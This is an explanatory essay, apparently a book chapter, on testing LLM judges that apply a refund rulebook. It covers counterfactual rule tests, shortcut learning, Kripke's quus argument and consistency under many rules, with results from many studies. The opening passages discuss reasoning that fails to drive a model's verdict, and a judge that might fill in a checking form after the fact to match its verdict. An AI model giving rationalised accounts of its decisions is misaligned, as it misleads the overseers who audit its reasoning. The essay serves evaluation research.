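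An explanation that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it, because a language model writes one token at a time. Reasoning that comes before the verdict can influence it, but may have little effect. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematical questions. In another experiment, replacing correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't reduce a model's performance on a formal task. The same laboratory found that a model trained only on correct reasoning still sometimes gave invalid reasoning with a correct solution.

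Researchers disagree about how far to generalise from this. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the company's proof on the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, was "reasoning like a human would". All the researchers interviewed accepted that negative results, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems. But developers often build closed-book judges from small open models, so the negative results may be more relevant to them.

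Poor measurement can also make explanations look less reliable than they are. Wang first compared Haiku's actions with conclusions that a simple program had extracted from its free-text reasoning, and 26% appeared to conflict. The program had often extracted options that the model mentioned and then rejected. When the model stated its decision on a labelled line, only 0.7% of its actions conflicted with that decision, although the decision didn't always follow from the reasoning above it.

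A faulty explanation is a useful warning even when the verdict is right. Some of the decision-tree models reached the right verdict but cited conditions that didn't exist, and some models in the arithmetic and logic tests chose correctly after faulty reasoning.

Such faults would be easier to find if the judge filled in a short form before giving its verdict. The form would record the number of days since delivery, whether the item was faulty, whether the seller disclosed the fault in writing, and which rule decides the case. A program could then check whether the verdict follows from these entries. This would catch a judge that recorded a written disclosure and passed the late refund anyway, as Haiku did with its poker rule. But the judge could still reach a verdict first and fill in the form to match. The developer can only find out whether the disclosure affected the verdict by removing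 it from the listing and running the judge again.

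## Telling rule application from a learned shortcut

Removing the disclosure from the kettle's listing tests only one pair of cases. A judge could get both right while following a rule other than R3, such as "fail late refunds if the listing mentions a loose lid". That rule would agree with the rulebook on all the training data if loose lids were the only disclosed faults in it.

Many different rules fit any finite set of verdicts. Suppose a developer trains a judge on cases x_1 to x_n with verdicts v_1 to v_n. A rule f assigns a pass or a fail to every possible case, and it fits the training data if

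f(x_i) = v_i for every i from 1 to n

If m possible cases are missing from the data, 2^m rules fit, because each missing case could go either way. The refund rules distinguish only six combinations of facts. If the data contain no late refunds for disclosed faults, m is 1, and both the full rulebook and a version without R3 fit. But a judge reads text, and texts also differ in product, length, tone and wording, which makes m very large. How the judge treats new cases therefore depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning and on how fine-tuning changes its weights.

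### Kripke's quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The answer seems to be 125. But a sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus:

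x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5 otherwise

If so, the right answer is 5. Every sum the person has done so far fits both functions. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's explanation of why past practice can't settle the matter: "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

The sceptic's question remains even if we say the person learned a procedure for adding, not just a list of sums. The lecture notes *Kripkenstein* (2009) explain that any procedure is stated in further words, and the sceptic can ask the same question about those. If adding means counting two heaps together, perhaps "count" also had an unusual meaning for large heaps. R3 has a similar gap, because its text doesn't settle whether a chat message counts as "in writing". A judge that can recite R3 perfectly might treat chat messages either way.

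Another reply is that the person would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that their dispositions cover only numbers small enough to handle. Dispositions also describe what someone will answer, whereas a rule determines what they ought to. A judge's weights likewise determine how it will respond to a prompt, apart from random sampling, but not whether the response is correct.

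The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* stresses that the sceptic is asking whether any fact makes it true that the person meant plus, not how anyone could find out. Much of this puzzle doesn't arise for a refund judge, because the company wrote R3 and can decide whether a chat message counts. But the company still can't be sure from a finite test that the judge will agree with it about other cases.

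### Longer problems under the same rule

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) turns the argument into a test for language models. The training data correspond to the sums already done, and a correct answer on a held-out example only adds one more sum to the list. The researchers therefore kept the rule fixed and made the problems longer. They tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters, none of which were LLM judges.

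Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned to add numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94% of new sums in that range right, but only 0.1% with numbers of 16 or 17 digits. Qwen3-0.6B was fine-tuned on numbers of up to 20 digits, and its accuracy fell from 76% to zero when the numbers were one or two digits longer. When the researchers added information about which column each digit belonged to, it got 73% of those longer sums right. This information doesn't include how to carry, but it evidently changed how the model extended the pattern in its training examples.

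Stating the procedure in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse either. Barman and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt told it to assume they were, read from left to right, and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This improved accuracy on short and moderately long sequences, but it still collapsed on longer ones. A refund judge would have a similar task if it had to check every reply in a long conversation.

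In another test, models received a step-by-step procedure for addition in the prompt and had to record every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit sums to 39% on 35-digit sums, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to zero.

A model's accuracy can fall on longer sums even when it applies the right rule. If it made an error on 2.7% of digits, it would get about 87% of five-digit sums and 38% of 35-digit sums right, which is close to Qwen's results. The steps Qwen recorded are better evidence of whether it used the rule. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record. Across all lengths, it wrote the right carry digit about half the time, no better than always writing the same digit. In one case it recorded only zeros for the result and then gave the correct total, so it must have reached the total some other way.

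The researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, and they acknowledge that longer numbers are also harder for a model to represent. The results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest current models. They, and especially the sudden drop just beyond the training range, are more relevant to a small closed-book judge that gives quick verdicts.

### Reliability over a known range

A company needs a judge that gives the right verdicts on the cases it will receive. It doesn't have to rule out every quus-like alternative, because a rule that differs from R3 only for products the company will never sell does no harm. Kripke's own solution is broadly similar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it allows us to say that someone means plus if their answers agree with ours in enough cases.

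Barman and colleagues point out that other people continue to correct a human speaker, whereas a model's benchmark is a fixed record of past judgments. A company can reduce this difference by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts for as long as it uses the judge.

The company also has to define the range of cases. For refunds, that range would include days since delivery, kinds of product and fault, ways a seller might disclose a fault, and conversation length. Llama-3.2-1B's results show that accuracy can disappear just outside the range of the training data, so the test should include the longest conversations and the longest delays between delivery and refund that the company expects.

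### A shortcut for the refund rules

Suppose a judge has learned to fail any reply that mentions a late refund and to pass everything else. Out of 1,000 replies, 90 grant a late refund that breaks the rules, and 10 grant one that the rules allow because the goods had an undisclosed fault. The other 900 comply with the rules and don't mention a late refund. The shortcut's accuracy is 99%, its false-accept rate is zero, and its false-reject rate is 1.1%. But it wrongly fails all 10 replies that correctly apply the exception for faulty goods.

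The table shows which probe questions would reveal this. Every reply in it includes a case number, so R4 plays no part.

| Case | Correct verdict | Shortcut's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The reply grants a refund for a sound jacket and says it is late. | Fail | Fail |
| The reply grants a late refund for the kettle, whose loose lid was in the listing. | Fail | Fail |
| The reply grants a refund on day 12. | Pass | Pass |
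| The reply grants a late refund for a radio with an undisclosed fault. | Pass | Fail |
| The reply grants a late refund for a kettle whose fault the shop had mentioned only by phone. | Pass | Fail |
| The reply refuses a refund for a sound jacket because it would be late. | Pass | Fail |
| The reply grants a refund for a sound jacket without mentioning the date, but the order record shows that it is day 41. | Fail | Pass |

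The exception and near-miss items expose the shortcut, but the kettle case doesn't. The last two rows distinguish a judge using the shortcut from one that has learned only R1, which would get both rows right because it considers what the reply does and when. A developer who found errors in those rows would need training cases that separate a reply's wording from its effect, as well as more examples of the exception.

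### Fine-tuned judges as classifiers

There is evidence that fine-tuned judges learn shortcuts. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024; published 2025) tested four early judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters: JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. These judges rate the general quality of chatbot answers and don't apply a company's rules. They did about as well as GPT-4, then a leading model, on tests that resembled their own training data.

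The fine-tuned judges did much worse on pairs in which the wrong answer was better written than the right one. On four sets of such pairs, they chose correctly 17% to 47% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 64% to 77%. The fine-tuned judges had evidently learned to favour polished writing, which usually goes with quality.

Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned the judges into "task-specific classifiers". To support this, they trained DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth of the judges' size that can't write text, on the same data. It scored 81% on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82% for a full language model with the same training. The two also agreed with each other much more than either did with GPT-4. These results show that the task needed little of the larger model's ability, although two models could also agree because both had learned the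 right standard. The errors on well-written wrong answers are better evidence of a shortcut.

The judges also made little use of new instructions. Auto-J scored 58% on a test of factual accuracy when the prompt asked about accuracy, and 60% with its usual prompt. But on one safety test, the adapted prompt raised its score from 72% to 87%, so it hadn't completely lost the ability to follow instructions.

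It isn't necessarily a fault for a closed-book judge to be a classifier for one task. A company with a single rulebook wants such a classifier, provided that it relies on the right facts. Huang and colleagues also found a way to use such judges on the cases they can handle. They subtracted the original model's confidence from the judge's confidence in its output, and sent the half of the cases with the lowest differences to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM's average score across four tests from 70% to 78%, against 79% for GPT-4 alone. However, a judge can be very confident when it relies on a shortcut that worked throughout its training data.

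Some later developers trained judges on many different rules, so that memorising one standard wouldn't be enough. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes safety filters that read a list of rules written by the user and check a conversation against it. Of the models compared, its largest, DynaGuard-8B, had the best average score on six safety benchmarks and on DynaBench, a test with rules not in its training data. But a high score on unfamiliar rules doesn't show that a verdict depends on the rule the conversation breaks.

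### Changing the rule and keeping the case

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) studied this by asking models to score texts given a general request to judge quality, the name of a criterion such as "coherence", or a full description of each score. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human scores was 0.41 with the general request and 0.47 with either the name or the full description. Across all models and criteria, more detailed instructions improved the correlation by 4% at most.

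Judges may still use detailed rules despite this result. GPT-4 Turbo had already learned what coherence means, so a definition could add little, but a model couldn't infer a 30-day limit from the name "refund policy". The study also measured average agreement with people, and a rule's effect is easier to see when only the rule changes.

A counterfactual rule test does this. The developer keeps the case exactly as it was, changes or removes one rule, and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. For the kettle reply on day 41, the correct results would be:

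| Change to the rulebook | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| No change | Fail |
| Remove R3 | Pass |
| Extend the limit in R1 to 60 days | Pass |
| Make R3 apply only to disclosures by phone | Pass |
| Remove R2 | Fail |
| Remove R4 | Fail |

The shortcut would give a fail in every row. The last two rows test for a judge that changes its verdict whenever the rulebook changes. Removing R2 makes no difference because R3 had already cancelled it, and R4 never applied to this reply.

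Li and colleagues, who built the LPG safety filter, ran this kind of test on Qwen3-4B, on a version of it that reasons first, and on DynaGuard-8B. All three had the rules in their prompts. The researchers took conversations that broke a rule and removed only that rule from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases and the reasoning version in 82%, but DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%.

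When Li and colleagues removed the whole list of rules, all three models labeled nearly everything safe. DynaGuard's verdicts evidently still depended on having some rules in the prompt, but much less on whether the relevant one was among them. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy on another set of cases from 82% to 74%, while the accuracy of the reasoning version of Qwen hardly changed.

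Li and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning eroded the model's ability to reason about policies. The comparison doesn't establish that, because Qwen3-4B is smaller than the model DynaGuard-8B was built from. It is also unclear from the description of the test whether the rates include conversations that a model had already called safe with the rule in place. If they do, Qwen3-4B's 64% is too high, since it missed many of the violations to begin with. DynaGuard's 36% would also be too high, so its result is poor either way.

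LPG's training aims to prevent this failure. No two training examples have the same list of rules, so the model can't memorise a list or its order, and it has to name the rule behind each "unsafe" verdict. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and some violated rules removed, LPG-4B was right 72.2% of the time, DynaGuard-8B 71.8% and DynaGuard-4B 59.5%. The gain over DynaGuard-4B, a model of the same size, is large, but the score combines several kinds of change and doesn't show how often LPG's verdict flipped when a rule was missing. A closed-book judge with one rulebook can't train on a new list for every example, so its developer has to vary the cases instead.

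### Verdicts that follow from the wording

A judge's verdicts can also be predictable from the text of the rules alone. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by clinicians. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, judged whether answers from four other models met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict these verdicts without seeing the conversation or the answer, only the criterion. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails) was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

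Criteria that the judge marked as unmet tended to be longer, and words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in them. But even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria alone. If few answers mention a rare drug interaction, a classifier can learn to predict a fail for any criterion about it. The prediction result justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers.

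In another counterfactual rule test, Bagaria and colleagues then reversed the meaning of 1,000 criteria while keeping the answers fixed. The verdict reversed for only 17% of Gemma's answers and 32% of Llama's. In most of the other cases, the judge marked the answer as meeting neither version. Some of those verdicts could be correct. Although the researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that gives no dose fails both "states the correct dose" and "states an incorrect dose". Deleting a rule, as Li and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

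A closed-book judge has no criteria in its prompt, but the wording of the cases can give it similar clues. To check for this, its developer could train a simple classifier to predict the judge's verdicts on late refunds for faulty items from the customer's messages, without the listing. The messages shouldn't reveal whether the seller disclosed the fault. If the classifier still predicts nearly all of these verdicts, the judge is probably relying on something other than the disclosure.

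### When the rule can't be deleted

A developer can't delete R3 from a closed-book judge in the same way, because no identifiable group of weights contains it. Telling the judge in the prompt to ignore R3 is a poor substitute. The agents that Liu and colleagues trained only on trajectories failed every task when the prompt changed part of their policy. A similar failure could mean that the judge learned R3 too firmly to set it aside, or that it never used R3 and doesn't connect the instruction with anything.

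The simplest alternative is to change the facts. The developer writes pairs of late-refund cases that differ only in whether the listing mentions the fault, and counts how often the verdict changes from fail to pass when the mention is removed. The developer also writes pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the kettle, for which the verdict should stay the same.

Bagaria and colleagues ran a test of this type on their open-book judge. The judge graded two answers against the same criterion, one written to meet it and one written to break it. Across 493 pairs, the verdict changed in the right direction 37.7% of the time, changed in the wrong direction 17.8% of the time, and stayed the same in the rest. Random verdicts would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so the judge did only somewhat better than chance. Another small model wrote the answers, and some may have been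 unclear despite a manual check.

Changing the facts shows whether the judge responds to disclosure, but not where that response comes from. Even before fine-tuning, the model might have judged it unfair to return an item for a fault the buyer knew about. Running the same pairs on the original model would show how much of the effect was already there.

To test the rule itself, the developer can train a second judge. It gets the same cases as the first, but with explanations and verdicts that follow a rulebook without R3. The two judges should then disagree about late refunds for disclosed faults and agree about everything else. Training runs also differ by chance, so the developer needs a third judge that learns the original rules from a different random starting point. The effect of R3 on these cases is roughly

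effect = disagreement between judges with and without R3 − disagreement between two judges with R3

If the first figure is 85% and the second is 5%, R3 accounts for about 80 percentage points. Training a second judge is practical when the judges are small, since the RubriX judge took less than three hours to train. But the comparison tests the training method more than any particular judge, because the second judge has different weights from the one the company will use.

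A developer could run the test on a single judge by using identifiers like those of Liu and colleagues. The developer would train the judge on two rulebooks, one with R3 and one without, and mark each training case with the identifier of the rulebook that applies. At test time, only the identifier on the kettle case would change. A fail under the identifier for the rulebook with R3 and a pass under the other would be strong evidence that the judge had learned R3 as something separate from the case. But the judge would have more to learn and might mix up the two rulebooks, so the developer would also need to check that the verdicts on sound items and undisclosed faults stay the same under both.

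## Many rules, exceptions and chains of steps

A judge that has learned R3 still has to use it together with the other rules. To fail the kettle reply for the right reasons, it has to count the days since delivery, compare them with the limit, recognise the loose lid as a fault, find the lid in the listing, accept the listing as written disclosure before the sale, and combine R1, R2 and R3 in the right order. If each of these six steps is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is

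0.95^6 ≈ 0.74

To get the whole chain right 95% of the time, the judge would need about 99.1% accuracy on each step. Its verdicts may be right more than 95% of the time, since a chain with a wrong step can still end in the right verdict.

### When errors are not independent

Errors often have a common cause. A judge that skips the product listing will miss both that the lid was mentioned and that this was in writing. If all six kinds of error always occurred on the same cases, 95% of chains would be right, compared with only 70% if no two ever occurred on the same case. Independent errors are therefore close to the worst case for a given accuracy per step.

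Steps can also depend on each other because one uses the result of another. The exact formula for a chain is

P(all right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right | step 1 right) × P(step 3 right | steps 1 and 2 right) × …

where the bar means "given that". A developer who measures the accuracy of step 6 over complete runs will include errors that began at step 2, and multiplying such figures counts the same mistake several times. Supplying the correct results of the earlier steps, as the Hitachi researchers did, avoids this.

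Longer policies can make each step harder too. Before training their models on decision trees, Wang and colleagues tested models with the tree in the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 72% right on trees with two levels, 32% with four and 13% with six. If its accuracy per level had stayed constant, it would have got 52% with four levels and 37% with six. Its accuracy probably fell further because a deeper tree has more branches to search. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell only from 98% to 90%.

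Two studies show that when models write text under many instructions, their chance of following all of them can fall quickly, though following rules is a different task from judging by them. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 constraints at a time, such as a word count or a forbidden letter, and checked the results with programs. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time on average but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, and those that did coincide tended to share a feature of the text, such as a wrong number of sentences.

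The 5.7% is far above 41% raised to the eighth power, which is less than 0.1%. The averages pool strong and weak models, and a few strong models account for much of the joint success. The chain calculation therefore needs the particular judge's accuracy on cases of similar difficulty. The other study, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that met every rule.

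### Judging by 57 rules at once

A judge has to keep track of all the rules, even though it doesn't have to write a response that satisfies them. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's verdict on one rule depends on which other rules are in the prompt. They took 57 rules from a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave. Six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, read 500 exchanges between a user and an AI system and decided whether the response broke the rules. The judges did this both with all 57 rules in one prompt and with a separate prompt for each rule. The researchers repeated every call five times.

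A judge could answer yes (1), unsure (½) or no (0). Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the whole set, so a judge is inconsistent on a case s when

Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_ci(s)

Y_C(s) is the judge's verdict with the full ruleset C in the prompt. Y_ci(s) is its verdict on the single rule c_i, and max takes the highest of the single-rule verdicts.

Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of the cases when given two rules chosen at random, and on 40% to 80% when given all 57. Nearly all the change was towards leniency. In one case, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the response gave a dose and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but when given all 57, it reported no "major violations" and passed the response.

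Liao and colleagues checked whether the judges were just bad at combining verdicts. They made each judge list a verdict on every rule before giving an overall one, and the overall verdict almost always matched the list. The verdicts on individual rules must therefore have changed, and the change was statistically significant for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. Some of the largest changes were on style rules, such as "be concise and conversational", where leniency does little harm. But judges also became more lenient about preventing imminent real-world harm and about staying within an agreed scope of autonomy, both of which OpenAI places in its highest tier.

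The rise with the number of rules could come from false alarms in the single-rule checks rather than from judges missing more violations. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its single-rule checks. If these errors are independent, 57 checks will produce at least one false alarm for 44% of compliant responses. The judge would then look lenient with the full set even if its full-set verdicts were correct. The study has no verdicts known to be correct, so it shows that the two procedures disagree but not which one is more accurate.

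### Instructions and training for consistency

Asking a judge to go through the rules one by one had mixed results. Liao and colleagues compared a plain request for a verdict with a prompt that encouraged the judge to consider each rule and one that required it to record a verdict on each. Requiring a verdict on each rule made three judges more consistent, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and two less consistent, including Claude Haiku 5.5. With the plain request, judges tended to examine only the rules that looked most relevant, or to focus on one rule and overlook the rest.

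Reinforcement learning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-4-31B, an open model, and rewarded each full-ruleset verdict according to how likely it was to match the original model's combined single-rule verdicts. On new cases, the inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The trained model's full-ruleset verdict differed from the original's in 36.4% of cases, but its single-rule verdicts changed in only 3.7%. The researchers wanted roughly this result, since the model could also have become consistent by changing how it judged every rule. Its reasoning about the full ruleset grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens and covered each rule in more depth.

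However, the model was trained to match its own stricter single-rule verdicts, including any false alarms in them. Liao and colleagues say that training the single-rule verdicts to match the full-ruleset ones would be equally valid. A company has to decide which standard it wants before it trains a judge to be consistent. For a refund judge, it could choose between them using a sample of replies graded by people.

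### Rules that change one another's meaning

There is a good argument that a judge should read a rule differently when it can see the others. Lawyers call one version of this the whole-text canon, which holds that the parts of a legal text must be read together. The refund rulebook has to be read this way, because a late refund for the radio with the undisclosed fault fails under R1 alone but passes under R1 to R3. Under the formula that Liao and colleagues use, the fail under R1 would count as a violation of the whole rulebook, so a judge that gave both correct verdicts would be scored as inconsistent.

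They partly allow for this by including, in the prompt for a single rule, any other rule it refers to and any "meta-rules" about how the rules relate. R1 doesn't mention R2 or R3, so this would help only if someone had classed those two as meta-rules. The version of the Model Spec in the main experiment also had no stated order of priority. It asked for both "concise and conversational" responses and thorough ones, and a judge that reads both rules might reasonably excuse a long answer.

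The melatonin verdict is harder to defend this way. Haiku identified the missing advice to consult a doctor and treated it as a minor concern, but none of the rules made an exception for minor violations. Liao and colleagues argue that if some rules are meant to soften others, the ruleset should specify this.

Writing down the priorities helps some judges. When the prompt included OpenAI's ranking of the rules, inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and didn't clearly change for one. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of cases when the researchers checked only the highest tier for missed violations. The researchers also had a model rewrite the ruleset repeatedly to remove ambiguity. The two best versions added explicit priorities and exemptions. With these versions, 18% and 21% of new cases went from inconsistent to consistent, and 4% went the other way.

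The refund rules already state their exceptions, so a developer should test R1 to R3 as one unit and R4 as another. Asking about R1 on its own would create disagreements that aren't errors.

### One criterion at a time or a whole checklist

A test needs reference answers to show whether separate questions produce better verdicts or only different ones. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a set of 3,486 judgments, each on whether a response to an instruction meets one criterion. On a sample of these, they compared judging each criterion in its own call with judging the whole checklist in one pass. The table gives balanced accuracy.

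| Method | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion, reasons before the verdict | 82% | 77% |
| One criterion, verdict only | 75% | 69% |
| Whole checklist, reasons before the verdicts | 70% | 70% |
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 63% | 61% |

Separate calls and written reasons both helped, and they also brought different judges' scores closer together. On one set of responses, three judges' scores ranged from 55% to 80% with a bare checklist, and from 62% to 74% with separate calls and written reasons.

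The benefit of separate calls is probably smaller on ordinary cases. To build the set, Pan and colleagues had four models judge whole checklists and threw out every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, and where all four now agreed, their answer became the reference. The set therefore contains only criteria on which the models disagreed when judging whole checklists, and many of its reference answers come from separate calls, the method that scored better. When people checked 160 of the answers, they agreed with 85%.

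*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found less reason to prefer separate calls when it compared the two methods on medical conversations from HealthBench and two other datasets. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on every criterion under both methods in only 36% of the medical conversations. Chance variation between runs can't explain this, since every model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when it repeated a judgment. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also changed verdicts. Scores could shift in either direction. In one example, judging three criteria together raised one score from 3 to 4 and lowered another from 3 to 2 for the same response.

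To remove this effect, the researchers trained models with a form of on-policy distillation. The student judges all the criteria together. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, reads the student's analysis of each criterion with only that criterion in the prompt. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. On scientific questions, the share of responses for which Qwen3-8B gave fully matching verdicts rose from 22% to 59%.

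More consistent verdicts weren't always better. On the medical conversations, training raised the agreement of Llama-3.1-8B's joint verdicts with GPT-4.1's from 73% to 76%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 77% to 73%. Before training, both models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they judged the criteria together than when they judged them separately. This is weak evidence because GPT-4.1 is itself an imperfect judge, but the researchers also acknowledge that related criteria may provide useful context.

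Separate calls are expensive for an open-book judge with a long rulebook if each call has to include the surrounding rules. They would cost much less with a closed-book judge, because the questions could name the topics without quoting the rules. The developer could ask in one call whether a late refund was allowed and in another whether the reply gave a case number. By comparing these answers with the judge's overall verdict, the developer could also run the consistency test of Liao and colleagues, even though this judge's rules can't be taken out one at a time.

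### Omitted rules and lost conclusions

Many rulebooks require a judge to select a few relevant rules from a long list and use the conclusion from one to apply the next. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on this with 96 invented scenarios. Each scenario required five rules from a list of 200 in the prompt. The researchers extracted simple if-then rules from sources such as government reports and contracts, then added conditions, exceptions, conflicts and priorities over five rounds.

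The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 54 out of 100 when the five rules came from the same kind of source. When they came from different kinds, the best was Claude Opus 4.6 with 50. A model could fail in several ways at once, and the researchers sorted the failures by type:

| Type of error | All answers | Answers citing all five rules |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a relevant rule | 72% | – |
| Misapplied a rule it cited | 55% | 66% |
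| Mishandled an exception or conflict | 70% | 57% |
| Failed to connect the steps | 87% | 75% |
| Gave an inconsistent final answer | 64% | 66% |

Finding all the rules was therefore far from enough. Models often failed to carry an intermediate conclusion forward to the step that needed it. Only 14% of answers met the standard for following the chain of dependencies, while 83% met the standard for citing rules in the requested format. The researchers modified the rules in six ways. Exceptions were the hardest, and models applied only 35% of them correctly.

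Scores depended more on the length of the chain than on its shape. The average fell from 68 for chains of two steps to 40 for three and 31 for four, while scenarios in which several later steps depended on one conclusion were no harder than others. The kettle case also has dependent steps, because whether R2 applies depends on what the judge concluded about R3.

A longer list of rules also made the task harder. When the prompt contained only the five relevant rules, MiniMax-M2.7 cited 85% of them. With 200 rules in the prompt, it cited 59% of the relevant ones, and its score fell from 41 to 25.

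These figures probably understate how well current judges would do, so the order of difficulty is more informative than the scores. Yu and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, and an answer got no credit for partly meeting a standard. The rules had also been deliberately complicated over five rounds, which few companies would do to the rules they give their staff.

### Recent models with real rule documents

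*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models as agents that can search files and run code for up to 30 minutes. Its 240 tasks cover tax, databases, cybersecurity, software policy, procurement and games. The rules come from real documents, and the facts of each case are spread over several files. The study compares how well models identify the relevant rules, apply rules that someone has already selected, and do both.

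GPT-6.1 Sol did best on all three tasks, scoring 62 out of 100 for identifying rules, 60 for applying them and 55 for the full task. The other models scored between 27 and 51 on the full task. Scores for the last two tasks combine the correctness of the answer with the quality of the reasoning, so the share of correct answers was higher than these scores.

Average scores on the full task fell from 76.5 for cases with at most three rules to 23.6 for those with at least 14. Longer chains of dependent rules had a similar effect. But the number of rules can't be the only cause, so a company can't predict a judge's accuracy from that number alone. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 86 on tax cases, which had about 12 rules on average, but 27 on procurement cases, which had about nine.

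An early mistake can cause errors in later steps. In one game, a protective ward disappears the first time something triggers it. GPT-6.1 Sol applied this rule correctly and kept track of what happened afterwards. Qwen3.8-Flash found the same rule but treated the ward as still active, so it misjudged later events and gave a wrong answer. A refund judge that misreads the delivery date at the start of a long conversation could make later errors in the same way.

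Yuan and colleagues found that in 55% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures, the earliest decisive error was choosing the wrong rules despite having the evidence. Surprisingly, supplying the correct rules raised its score by only five points, and the scores of six other models by four to eight. Many of the cases must have contained a later difficulty that the model would have failed on anyway. These results suggest that trouble finding the right rules would, by itself, lower a closed-book judge's score by a fairly small amount. But a closed-book judge also can't reread the documents, as the models in the test could.

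### Training a model to select rules step by step

In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to train the missing skill directly. Their test, RuleWorld, contains 4.94 million artificial rules, such as a rule that anyone who is happy goes to the forest. A model can't answer from common sense, so it has to find the rule and apply it. Some questions need one rule, some several independent rules, and some a chain in which each conclusion leads to the next rule.

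Their method, DynaRule, keeps the rules outside the weights. A separate model turns each rule into lists of numbers, which DynaRule inserts into the part of the answering model's working memory that normally stores the processed prompt. Training teaches the answering model to focus on the relevant rules and to produce a special marker whenever another search is needed. The marker triggers a new selection of rules, which replaces the previous one. The table shows how often a trained Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly when the rules were in ordinary language.

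| Type of question | 100 rules | 1,000 rules | 10,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| 2–4 independent rules | 100% | 98% | 86% |
| 5–8 independent rules | 98% | 96% | 73% |
| Chain of two steps | 92% | 84% | 60% |
| Chain of three steps | 96% | 64% | 16% |
| Chain of four steps | 70% | 68% | 24% |

With 10,000 rules, the model did much better at applying up to eight independent rules than at following a chain of three steps. Scores don't consistently fall from three steps to four, so small differences between them probably mean little. The model selected the right rules less often at later steps, which fits the idea that an early error misdirects the search.

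Training still made a large difference. Averaged over all question types and two ways of writing the rules, DynaRule scored 57% with 10,000 rules, compared with 37% for the best earlier method. With 1,000 rules, it also did better than much larger models that had the rules in their prompts, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. On rules from outside its training set, its score with 10,000 rules fell only from 57% to 50%, so it had learned a general way to select rules.

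When the researchers removed the correct rules from DynaRule's working memory, its accuracy fell sharply, often to zero, so it isn't evidence that a model can apply rules without looking them up. Its success suggests that a judge can benefit from training on how to select and apply rules even if the rules remain available.

### Does a closed-book judge have to do worse?

Nearly all of these tests supplied the rules. It seems to follow that a closed-book judge would do worse, since it has to remember the rules as well as apply them. If a verdict needs m rules, and the judge recalls each one correctly with probability r, then

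closed-book accuracy = r^m × open-book accuracy

assuming that recall errors are independent and always lead to a wrong verdict. With three rules and r = 95%, the judge would keep 86% of its open-book accuracy. At r = 99.5%, it would keep 98.5%. A short rulebook that the judge has memorised almost perfectly therefore costs it little, but a long chain of half-remembered rules costs a great deal. An open-book judge can also go back to R3 if its reasoning goes wrong, while a closed-book judge that has misremembered R3 has nothing to correct it.

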